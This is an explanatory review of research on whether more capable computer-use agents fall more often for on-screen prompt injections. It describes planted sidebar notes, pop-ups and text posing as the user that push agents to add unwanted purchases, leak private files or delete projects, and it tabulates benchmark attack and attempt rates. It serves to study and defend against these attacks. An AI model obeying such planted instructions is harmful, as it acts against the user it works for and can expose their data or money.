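# Are more capable computer-use agents more or less susceptible to on-screen injections?

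## How on-screen injections work and how susceptibility is measured

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer roughly as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. If a user asks for a hotel room on Friday night, the agent opens a browser, searches for a room, and fills in and submits the booking form. Along the way, it reads pages written by strangers, which may contain on-screen injections. An on-screen injection is readable text that a third party plants to make the agent act against the user's wishes. It is not obvious whether more capable agents should be more or less susceptible, because they might be better at recognizing an injection but might also be the only agents competent enough to carry out its instructions.

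In a harmless example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest room with free cancellation. The booking site rents out its sidebar, and a shuttle company has put a note there telling booking assistants to add an airport shuttle to the basket before they reserve a room. The user never asked for a shuttle. Researchers build similar cases for their tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack competition whose computer-use scenarios included booking systems with text planted in sidebars and adverts.

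### The agent's loop

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop of five steps. The software around the model captures the state of the screen, usually as a screenshot, and combines it with the user's request and the history so far. The model reasons about what to do next and issues an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, which ordinary software executes. A new screenshot shows the effect, and the loop starts again. Our booking agent might see a results page, click the cheapest room, get a screenshot of that room's page, scroll down to the cancellation terms, and continue until the confirmation appears.

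How much of its history the model sees depends on the setup. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models in *WASP*, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, using a setup published by Claude's developer, Anthropic. In that setup, the model receives the last ten screenshots and everything it has written, so it can still see the shuttle note several clicks after the sidebar has gone from the screen.

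Some agents work from text instead. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model a written list of the links, buttons and text boxes on a page, each with a reference label, so the model can click on an item by its label instead of finding it in an image. Other setups supply both text and images. An instruction that is in a page's code but never appears on the screen can reach an agent that reads the code, but not one that works only from screenshots. To attack a screenshot-only agent, the attacker has to put the instruction on the screen, where a person watching could also read it, though usually nobody is watching.

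### Text without an author

The browser may have a record that the sidebar came from an advertiser's server and the room price from the hotel's database, but the screenshot doesn't include that information. The agent receives both the note and the price as pixels, and it has to read the screen to get the price. Jones and colleagues count this lack of "input provenance tracking" (recording where each input came from) among the basic flaws in how people build these agents.

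As a partial remedy, developers label the parts of a model's input with roles, such as "user" for the person giving orders and "tool" for material from the outside world, and train the model to rank user instructions above tool content. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. Evtimov and colleagues could test models trained this way only on text versions of the pages, because the OpenAI interface they used did not at the time accept images in tool messages, which rank lowest.

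Even if a screenshot is correctly labeled as outside material, the label doesn't help the agent work out which on-screen instructions serve the user's request. In principle, the agent should take no orders from outside material. But web pages are full of instructions it should follow, such as "Enter the date as day/month/year" or "tick this box to accept the terms", and an agent that ignored them all could not book a room.

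Models also appear to respect the labels poorly, though the evidence comes from text, not screenshots. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models to detect which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then put text that sounded like a user inside tool tags, the classifiers for three models still gave it a probability of roughly 79 to 88% of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. They conclude that models infer who is speaking from how the words sound. If this carries over to words in an image, on-screen injections would work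 best when they sound like the user.

Anthropic's documentation for the *Computer use tool* warns that instructions on webpages or in images may override the user's. It also describes classifiers that scan screenshots for likely injections and, when they find one, prompt the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. These classifiers are safeguards, meaning protections outside the model's own behaviour, so an agent's scores with safeguards switched on are weaker evidence of how susceptible the model itself is.

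### The attacker's position

An on-screen injection is an indirect prompt injection that arrives through the screen. Indirect prompt injection is older than computer-use agents, and Greshake, Endres and colleagues named it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages, emails or files, someone with no access to the conversation can plant instructions in that data. They compared this to running untrusted code, since the data may act as a program. They also foresaw that once models could read images, attackers would hide instructions in them.

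Jones and colleagues assume a remote attacker who can shape the content the agent sees but cannot touch the model's weights or the platform it runs on. Benchmarks differ on how much of the page the attacker controls. Evtimov and colleagues allow only what an ordinary user of a site could do, such as opening an issue on a software-development site or posting a comment on a forum, and they rule out pop-ups and layout changes. They argue, sensibly, that somebody who controls a shop's checkout page can collect credit card numbers without hijacking an agent. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) sets similar limits for its tests, which cover both websites and the agent's own operating system. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker more control, delivering the planted text in pop-up adverts on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News.

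Studies also differ in how much the attacker knows about the user's task. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know what the user asked for. Liao and colleagues assume the same but let the attacker guess from the page, for example that a visitor to a booking site wants to book something. In Evtimov and colleagues' main results, the planted text mentions the user's actual goal. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen in real use.

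### Capability, attack success and attempts

Capability here means how well an agent does legitimate tasks when nobody is attacking it. No single number captures this, so each study uses a stand-in: the share of ordinary computer tasks completed, a score on a knowledge test, model size, or release date. These measures can rank the same agents differently. A newer model usually completes more tasks, but its developer has usually also trained it more against injections, so a comparison by release date mixes the effects of capability and that training.

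The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *Heads of Security* (2026), which concerns text-based agents, defines it in the usual way, as the fraction of runs in which the agent completes the injected task, according to fixed checks on the final state of the environment. In the booking case, the check would be whether the basket contains a shuttle. Screen benchmarks also measure how often attacks succeed, but they count in different ways.

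| Benchmark | What counts as a success | Out of what | Where the agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | A rule finds the attacker's goal achieved in the final state | 84 attack tasks | On the page with the planted text |
| Cao and colleagues | At least two of three AI judges say the agent completed the malicious task | All attack cases, averaged over three runs | On the attacked page, or with a link to it |
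| Liao and colleagues | A script finds the harm done in at least one of three runs | All attack cases | At the planted text; in a smaller test, at the beginning of the task |
| Dziemian and colleagues | The agent does the harmful thing and, in most scenarios, its final reply also hides this | Every attempt by a human participant | In a conversation that already contains the planted text |

These rates are not comparable. The competition produced 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or about 3%, across tool-using, coding and computer-use agents, and the attempts include every failed idea a participant tried while looking for a good one. Liao and colleagues report 43% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they count an attack as successful if it worked once in three runs. Rates also depend on how good the attacks are and how many tries the attacker gets, and they become outdated.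 *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that the original attacks of Evtimov and colleagues no longer succeed against recent models.

The attempt rate is the share of attacks in which the agent starts on the attacker's task, whether or not it finishes. Cao and colleagues define both rates over the same total:

attempt rate = N(attempted) / N

attack success rate = N(successful) / N

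Dividing the success rate by the attempt rate, which has the same denominator, gives the share of started attacks that the agent finished. On Cao and colleagues' Booking.com replica, Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a computer-use agent attempted the attacker's task in 59.4% of cases and completed it in 36.7%, so it finished about 62% of the attacks it started. They also tested UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces, and found that it fell for the attacks but wasn't capable enough to complete them, so it would look secure if judged by the success rate alone.

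An attempt alone leaves no result that a script can check, so researchers ask another language model to read the record of the run and judge whether the agent tried to carry out the injected task. Evtimov and colleagues ask their judge a slightly looser question, whether the planted text diverted the agent from the user's goal. These judges can be quite accurate. Cao and colleagues used a majority vote of three, which matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions. Liao and colleagues argue that a judge that reads the planted text may also be misled by it, so they use scripts to measure success and a model judge only for attempts.

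### Four stages of a successful attack

Success and attempt rates still leave a good deal bundled together. For the shuttle company to get its sale, the sidebar has to appear in one of the agent's screenshots. The agent has to make out the words. It has to treat them as something it should do, and not as an advert. Then it has to find the shuttle page, choose a date and put the right item in the basket without losing its way. Call these stages reaching, reading, adopting and completing. The probability that the attack succeeds is

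P(success) = P(reach) × P(read, given reached) × P(adopt, given read) × P(complete, given adopted)

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly, even if the stages are not independent, because each stage can happen only if the one before it did. The attempt rate is approximately the product of the first three terms.

The four numbers depend on the attack and the task as well as the agent. Cao and colleagues tested a browser agent that gets page text as well as images, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an email inbox containing planted messages. The agent attempted the attacker's task 96.67% of the time when its job was to reply to emails, and 16.67% of the time when its job was to summarise them. This may be because sending things fits with replying better than with summarising. Similarly, adding a shuttle fits with booking a hotel better than deleting a folder would.

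Reaching the injection is the easiest stage to isolate, because the experimenter can place the agent directly in front of the planted text. Liao and colleagues do this in their main setting because they had noticed GPT-4o failing to find the right page, which doesn't show that it would have resisted the injection. This setup makes P(reach) 1 for every agent, so the results leave out any effect of capability on reaching the text.

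It is much harder to tell whether an agent has read the planted text. One of the harmless tasks in *WASP* is to add a thumbs-up to an issue, which an agent could do without reading the issue. The results in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* support this. Its defence hides untrusted page content, and with it switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 still completed every harmless task in a strengthened version of the GitLab half of *WASP*. A pass on such a test can therefore mean either that the agent read the planted text and rejected it or that it never noticed the text.

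Text-based agents mostly avoid this problem because they receive the injection as text, which makes cleaner experiments possible. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) replays a text-based agent's run up to the first step at which the injection enters its context, then lets the agent continue from that point many times. The continuations differ only in what the model happens to generate afterwards, so the share that ends in compliance measures how the agent responds once exposed. Such experiments can provide a lot of evidence about whether agents adopt injected instructions, but very little about whether they read a sidebar in a screenshot.

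Whether an agent completes the attacker's task also depends on more than one thing. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that in nearly half of the attacks, its first action after encountering the injected text served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, and often it got confused and clicked on irrelevant things. Both count as failures to complete the attack, although only the confusion reflects a lack of skill.

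One experiment by Liao and colleagues gives rates for almost every step in the chain. They ran 50 attacks from the beginning of the task and sorted the outcomes by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't reach the planted text in 15 cases, ignored it in 3, tried and failed to complete the attacker's task in 7, and completed it in 25. That gives 35/50 = 0.70 for reaching, 32/35 = 0.91 for reading and adopting together, and 25/32 = 0.78 for completing, which multiply to 0.50. The 3 ignored cases could have been failures to read or refusals to adopt. The 0.91 is surely too high for attacks in general, because the researchers chose these 50 attacks for working best across agents.

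### Which way should capability push?

An agent that is harder to fool can still be more dangerous to use, as the example below illustrates with invented numbers. The weak agent often misses the sidebar, is fooled by most of what it reads there, and often makes mistakes when it acts. The strong agent misses almost nothing and is half as likely to be fooled by what it reads.

| Invented figures | Reach | Read | Adopt | Complete | Attack succeeds |
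|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | about 10% |
| Strong agent | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.90 | about 34% |

The strong agent buys the unwanted shuttle more than three times as often. The terms other than adoption multiply to 0.126 for the weak agent and 0.838 for the strong one, a ratio of about 6.7. To buy the shuttle only as often as the weak agent, the strong agent would need an adoption rate 6.7 times lower than the weak agent's, or about 12% instead of its current 40%. Most of the gap comes from completion, since the strong agent is three times as likely to complete the purchase.

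Two opposed hypotheses about real agents can be put in these terms. The first is that capability raises reaching, reading and completing, and that adoption does not fall fast enough to offset this. Evtimov et al. and Liao et al. lean towards this view if defences fail to keep pace. The second is that larger models, more reasoning before acting and training against injections lower adoption so much that the product falls despite the other factors. This requires adoption to fall on attacks that the model has not met before. Ye et al. doubt that it does, arguing that current models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and that a model which does not really perceive where text came from will fail on the next unfamiliar one.

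Each hypothesis could be right about a different period. The probabilities of reaching, reading and completing the injection cannot go above 1. In the invented example, their product for the strong agent is already 0.838, so perfecting all three would raise the attacker's success rate by less than a fifth. The probability of adoption can still fall through most of its range. Capability would therefore probably increase susceptibility most while agents are going from clumsy to competent. After that, susceptibility would depend almost entirely on whether agents adopt the injected instructions.

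## Whether stronger agents reach and read more planted text

An agent that fails to reach the hotel results never sees the shuttle note planted there, and an agent that can't read small print can't follow instructions written in it. Both failures protect the user by accident, and developers reduce that protection when they improve an agent's navigation and vision. The evidence is better on how often agents still fail to read planted text than on how often they fail to reach it.

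### Reaching the text

In the 50 full-length runs by Liao and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the planted text 15 times. Better navigation should reduce such misses when the text is on a page the agent must visit for the task, such as the page of the hotel the user wants. When the text is elsewhere, a more skilled agent might be less likely to see it. An agent that sorts by price and opens one result sees fewer adverts than one that browses ten pages.

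Because of such differences, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the company's tests of the model, uses a browser score that leaves out injections the model never viewed. Professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system in order to test it) developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran them on four Claude models in 129 web environments, ten times in each, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. The score is

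success rate given viewing = N(successful) / N(viewed)

This measure covers three of the four stages (reading, adopting and completing) and leaves out reaching. It is sensible for comparing how models respond to an injection, but it can rank two agents in the opposite order from the ordinary attack success rate, as in these invented figures.

| Invented figures | Injections planted | Viewed | Successful | Success rate given viewing | Success rate over all attacks |
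|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 100 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Strong agent | 100 | 90 | 27 | 30% | 27% |

The strong agent looks safer if we count only the injections it viewed, but more dangerous if we count them all. It views 2.25 times as many injections, while the success rate of those it views is lower by a factor of only 1.67, so more injections succeed against it overall. The 30% success rate among viewed injections is more useful to a developer checking whether training has made a model harder to fool, while the 27% rate among all injections is more useful to someone deciding which agent to trust with a credit card. Anthropic publishes success rates for viewed injections but not the number each model viewed, so its browser scores can't be converted into rates among all injections.

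The score can also mislead because the two agents may have viewed different injections. Suppose the crude attacks are on the first page and the clever ones are several clicks in. The weak agent then meets mostly crude attacks and looks more resistant than it is. Comparing the agents only on injections that both viewed would fix this.

A model may also have "viewed" planted content without reading it. In Anthropic's test, the content reaches the model through screenshots or a tool that returns the page's text, and the model may not make out the words of a note in a screenshot.

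### How small is too small?

The clearest measurements of legibility come from Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They printed each of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get a model to break its own safety rules, in black on a white image at twelve font sizes. They then told four vision-language models (models that take both images and text) to follow the instructions in each image. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with at some of those sizes, and when the same prompts were given as ordinary text.

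| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Given as text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

In these tests the user, not a third party, supplies the attack, so the percentages are little evidence about on-screen injections. The effect of text size is more useful. Compliance climbs steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then stays roughly flat up to 28, as one would expect if larger text helps the attacker only until the model can read it. GPT-4o complied far less often with images than with text even at the largest sizes, where it could presumably read every word, so that gap must come from something that happens after reading.

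Stronger models did not clearly have lower thresholds. At 6 pixels, the rate for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, was about half its peak, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about a twentieth of its peak. The difference might come more from how the images were prepared than from the models, since Balakrishnan and colleagues ran Qwen on their own server and reached the other three models through a commercial service.

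Website text is usually well above 10 pixels, so a model that receives the screen at full size should be able to read it. But the software around a model often shrinks images first, and halving a screenshot turns 12-pixel text into 6-pixel text. An agent could therefore start reading more injections just because its developer began sending sharper screenshots, which would also help it read legitimate text such as room prices.

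### Reading is not obeying

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested reading and obeying separately, though on single images, not agents. They printed a line on photographs telling the model to give a fixed answer, such as "sorry", when asked about the picture. To test obeying, they asked an ordinary question about the photograph and counted how often the model gave the planted answer. To test reading directly, they asked the model to output the instruction in the image.

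The smaller models did well on the reading test but mostly ignored the planted instruction. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) gave the planted answer 0.3% of the time, against about 90% for the 72-billion version. LLaVA-v1.6 rose from zero at 34 billion parameters to 69% at 72 billion. Since the small models could copy out the text, poor reading can't be the main reason they didn't obey it. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast, because Cheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply matched the planted answer exactly, so a small model that added a few words would score as resistant. Larger models also weren't always more obedient. InternVL-v2.5 fell from 26% at 38 billion parameters to 2% at 78 billion.

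The models that followed planted text did so more often when it was easier to read. The largest LLaVA model gave the planted answer 2% of the time when the text was 8 points high and 69% of the time when it was 20 points high.

A more recent study of web agents found the same pattern. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, placed images containing hidden instructions on web pages and recorded separately whether the agent reported the hidden text and whether it took an action that served the attacker. Gemini 3 Flash reported the text in 67.67% of cases and acted on it in 4.00%. GPT-4o, a much older model, reported it in 30.33% and acted on it in 3.67%. The newer model reported the text more than twice as often but was compromised at about the same rate, because it acted on roughly 6% of what it reported, compared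 with 12% for GPT-4o.

Zhao and colleagues also used comparison images whose hidden text was harder for the agents to recover. With the more readable images, Gemini reported the hidden text 1.8 times as often and took harmful actions 1.7 times as often. For GPT-4o the factors were 2.4 and 2.2. Within a single model, then, more reading does seem to produce more successful attacks, roughly in proportion. But the counts are tiny. Across 300 cases, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Agents can also read text without mentioning it, and Zhao and colleagues saw GPT-4o try controls on the page without having fully spelled out the hidden instruction.

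Concealed text is a hard case. For plainly visible text, the best recent comparison is in *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents that keep a memory between sessions. In one test, an agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 received pages from shops, travel sites and code repositories either as images or as text containing all the same words. A measure of the injection's effect was positive in 126 of 240 image cases and 144 of 240 text cases. If the agent was equally willing to follow planted instructions in both forms, it read about 88% of those it saw as images. That is a big assumption, given how differently GPT-4o treated text and images in the jailbreak test. Still, an agent that often failed to read its screenshots is very unlikely to have come so close to the text result.

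### VPI-Bench: eight agents on five sites

The benchmark by Cao and colleagues shows agents at work more fully, although it covers models from 2025. Of its 306 cases, 219 are for computer-use agents with access to a whole machine and 87 are for agents confined to a browser. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest pair of glasses on Amazon, a cheap hotel in New York, a summary of the BBC's news, or replies to messages and emails. The planted text might contain instructions to upload a private file, copy its contents into a form, delete it, or run commands fetched from the internet. Just over half of the cases combine a leak of private data with an unauthorized action.

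The two computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's software with its default protections and worked from screenshots. The six browser agents could also read the planted text in the page's code. Each table cell gives the attempt rate, then the attack success rate, both as percentages of all attack cases.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
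| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
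| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V3, browser | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

An agent can't attempt an instruction it hasn't reached and read, so the attempt rate is a lower bound on how often it reaches and reads the planted text. On Amazon, Booking.com and the BBC, the attempt rate is between 94.7% and 100% for every browser agent. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on those pages therefore isn't explained by how much of the planted text they read.

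Even a weak agent could read most of the planted text. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces, often misclicked and hallucinated buttons. It attempted the attacker's task in 78.95% of its Amazon cases and 70% of its Messenger cases, but never completed it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted far more attacks on the shopping and news pages as a browser agent than as a computer-use agent, but on Messenger it attempted fewer, at 23.3% in the browser and 59.0% for computer use. Reading text from code is easier than reading it from a screenshot, which could explain the shopping and news results but can't easily explain the Messenger result. The two versions also faced different cases, and Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's protections for the lower rates of the computer-use agents. A defensive warning that they added to the agents' instructions lowered the rates for some agents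 and sites and raised them for others.

Cao and colleagues also varied when the two computer-use agents encountered the attack in Messenger and Email. Early attacks put the planted text in the first screenshot, for example in the first email of the inbox, and late attacks put it in a later one, for example in the last email. If agents often gave up or got lost before the end, late attacks should have succeeded less often. They did against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they succeeded more often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both agents were highly vulnerable either way. Reaching the end of an inbox is easy, however, and longer tasks could give a different result.

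### What the jump between two Claude models shows

On the Amazon pages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 5.56% of attacks and completed 4.44%. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 47.78% and completed 31.67%. If release order is the measure of capability, the stronger agent appears about seven times as susceptible, judging by completed attacks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably attempted more attacks because it read more of the pop-ups or was readier to obey them. It is unlikely to have reached more of them, since the agents started on the attacked page or with a link to it. Better completion can't explain the rise, because an attempt counts whether or not the agent finishes. The newer model also finished a smaller share of the attacks it started, about 66% against the older model's 80%, though the 80% is based on only about ten attempts.

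The attempt rates alone can't separate these explanations, but another of Cao and colleagues' measurements nearly does. They had a language model review the runs in which the agent made no attempt and mark those where the agent showed awareness that the planted text was malicious or inappropriate. An agent that recognises an attack has presumably read it. On Booking.com, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 17.8% of the attacks and recognised another 64.4%, so it had read at least 82.2% of them. If it had read them all and attempted the same share of those it read, its attempt rate would have risen only to about 22%, far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59.4%.

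The results on the BBC pages are similar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read at least two thirds of the planted text there and attempted 1.1% of the attacks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 19.4%. Better reading could have multiplied the older model's attempts by at most 1.5, but the newer model's rate was more than 17 times as high. The Amazon pages used the same kind of pop-up, so most of the increase there probably also came from the newer model adopting the planted instructions more readily.

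This argument depends on a single model's reading of the logs. Some of the apparent recognition may have come from Anthropic's classifiers prompting the agent to be careful. The jump also didn't occur on every site. The two models were close on Messenger, and the older one attempted slightly more attacks on Email.

A cleaner experiment would stop each run at the first screenshot that contains the planted text and continue it in two copies. In one, the agent continues the user's task. In the other, the researcher asks it to transcribe all the text on the screen. The transcripts show what share of the text the agent can read, and dividing the attempts in the first copy by that share shows how often it adopts what it reads. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* replays text-based agents with a method that needs no access to the model's internals, so a version for screenshots should also work for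 commercial models.

Asking for a transcript directs the agent's attention to text it might otherwise skip while looking for a price. The researcher could check for this by replacing the injection with a harmless fact the user has asked for, such as the hotel's check-in time, in the same place and at the same size. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported the check-in time as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, better reading could not explain why the newer model attempted so many more attacks.

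## Whether stronger agents complete more of what an attacker asks

Buying the unwanted shuttle takes much the same skills as booking a room, so agents could become easier to exploit as they improve, even if they are no more likely to be fooled. Early versions of this argument come from research on text-only agents.

### Text-only agents that botch the attack

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 agents that call software tools, for example to read an email or transfer money. Each test begins when the agent has just fetched content for the user. In one case, the user has asked for reviews of a dentist, and the review that comes back is an instruction to schedule an appointment. The study paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. About half of the instructions aim to steal data, which takes two steps because the agent has to retrieve the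 data and then email it. The rest take one step, such as unlocking the user's front door.

The injection is already in front of the agent as text, so differences between agents come almost entirely from adopting and completing. Many of the weaker agents produced output that the researchers couldn't classify. Some ignored the required format, some fetched the same content again, and some wrote nothing of substance. Zhan and colleagues call the share of usable outputs the valid rate, so that

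success rate over all outputs = valid rate × success rate among valid outputs

The table gives all three as percentages for some of the agents. For Qwen and Llama, the number in the name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Agent | Valid rate | Success among valid outputs | Success over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 24.1 | 87.4 | 21.1 |
| Qwen-14B | 30.5 | 36.8 | 11.2 |
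| Qwen-72B | 89.8 | 23.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.7 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama2-70B | 45.1 | 86.9 | 39.2 |
| GPT-3.5, written instructions for tools | 76.6 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4, written instructions for tools | 98.8 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5, built-in tool format | 99.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4, built-in tool format | 99.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

With written instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complied with the attacker equally often when their outputs were valid. More attacks succeeded against GPT-4 overall only because it produced fewer invalid outputs. The overall rates for Qwen-7B and Qwen-72B are nearly the same, but Qwen-7B produced few valid outputs and complied in most of them, while Qwen-72B's outputs were nearly always valid and it complied in a much smaller share of them.

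The more capable models were also more likely to complete the second step of a data theft, which was emailing the retrieved data to the attacker. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, did so in 17.5% of the cases where it had retrieved the data, compared with 75.8% for GPT-3.5 and 97.7% for GPT-4.

Zhan and colleagues treat invalid outputs as a sign of incapability, and the share of valid outputs tended to rise with the models' Arena ratings, which come from people comparing chatbots' answers. But lack of skill can't fully explain the invalid outputs, because Llama2-13B gave a valid output in every control case with harmless content and in only 1.7% of cases with an injection. The injected instruction must have disrupted its output, perhaps because the model then had two requests to handle.

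The two GPT-4 rows also show how much can depend on adoption once an agent is skilled enough. Both rows list the same version of GPT-4, and its outputs were almost always valid. Yet attacks succeeded about 3.5 times as often when it had written instructions for calling tools as when it used its built-in format.

### The inverse-scaling claim

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave text-based agents longer tasks in which they had to work out which tools to call. It paired 97 user tasks, involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel, with attackers' tasks to make 629 attack cases. The planted text poses as an important message from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. A program then checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The paper measures capability as the share of user tasks that a model solves when there is no attack.

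| Model | User tasks solved without an attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6 | 25.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4 | 28.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 33.9 |

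Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be easier to attack. They called this a form of inverse scaling law, a pattern in which stronger models do worse. They said this may not be surprising, because models that struggle with user tasks often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has fooled them.

Capability and attack success are quite strongly related, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across the ten models, where 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical. Greater skill at completing tasks could explain much of this, according to a rough calculation that assumes the attacker's tasks were as hard as the users' tasks. Under that assumption, dividing each model's attack success rate by the share of user tasks it solved estimates how often it adopted the injection. Those estimates have a rank correlation with capability of only 0.33,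 which is too weak to distinguish from chance with ten models.

Skill probably doesn't fully explain why stronger agents complete more attacks, though. GPT-4o solved about twice as many user tasks as GPT-3.5 Turbo but carried out 5.7 times as many attacks. The attacker's tasks may have been harder than the users', which would magnify differences in skill, or GPT-4o may have been more likely to try to follow the attacker's instructions. Attempt rates would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the benchmark's three metrics measures them.

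Some attacks clearly failed for lack of skill. In one travel case, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information. GPT-4o never completed this attack, though it often managed one of the two parts.

Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, is the main exception to the trend. It solved nearly as many user tasks as GPT-4o, but attacks succeeded against it less than a quarter as often.

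### Web agents that start and don't finish

Evtimov and colleagues measured attempted as well as completed attacks by agents browsing copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software development. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Depending on the model and its setup, agents began the attacker's task in 16 to 86% of cases and finished it in 0 to 17%.

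The table shows results out of 84 attacks for agents without an added warning about injections. The counts were calculated from the published rates. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed in a separate test without injections.

| Agent | What it received | Attacks begun | Attacks finished | Share of begun attacks finished | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
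| GPT-4o-mini | Page text | 29 | 2 | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | Page text | 27 | 1 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | Page text and labelled screenshots | 36 | 3 | 8% | 14% |
| o1 | Page text | 72 | 14 | 19% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshots | 49 | 5 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshots | 45 | 3 | 7% | not given |

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" because the attacks were strong enough to divert the agents, and users were protected mostly by the agents' inability to finish what the attacker asked. They point to o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, as a sign of what will happen as agents improve, since it finished far more attacks than the other agents.

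The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks. When given page text, GPT-4o completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as o1 but finished a much smaller share of the attacks it began. The software around the two models also differed. At each step, GPT-4o received only the current page, its address and the user's request, so it could no longer see the attacker's note after leaving the page. The software for o1 kept up to three earlier observations.

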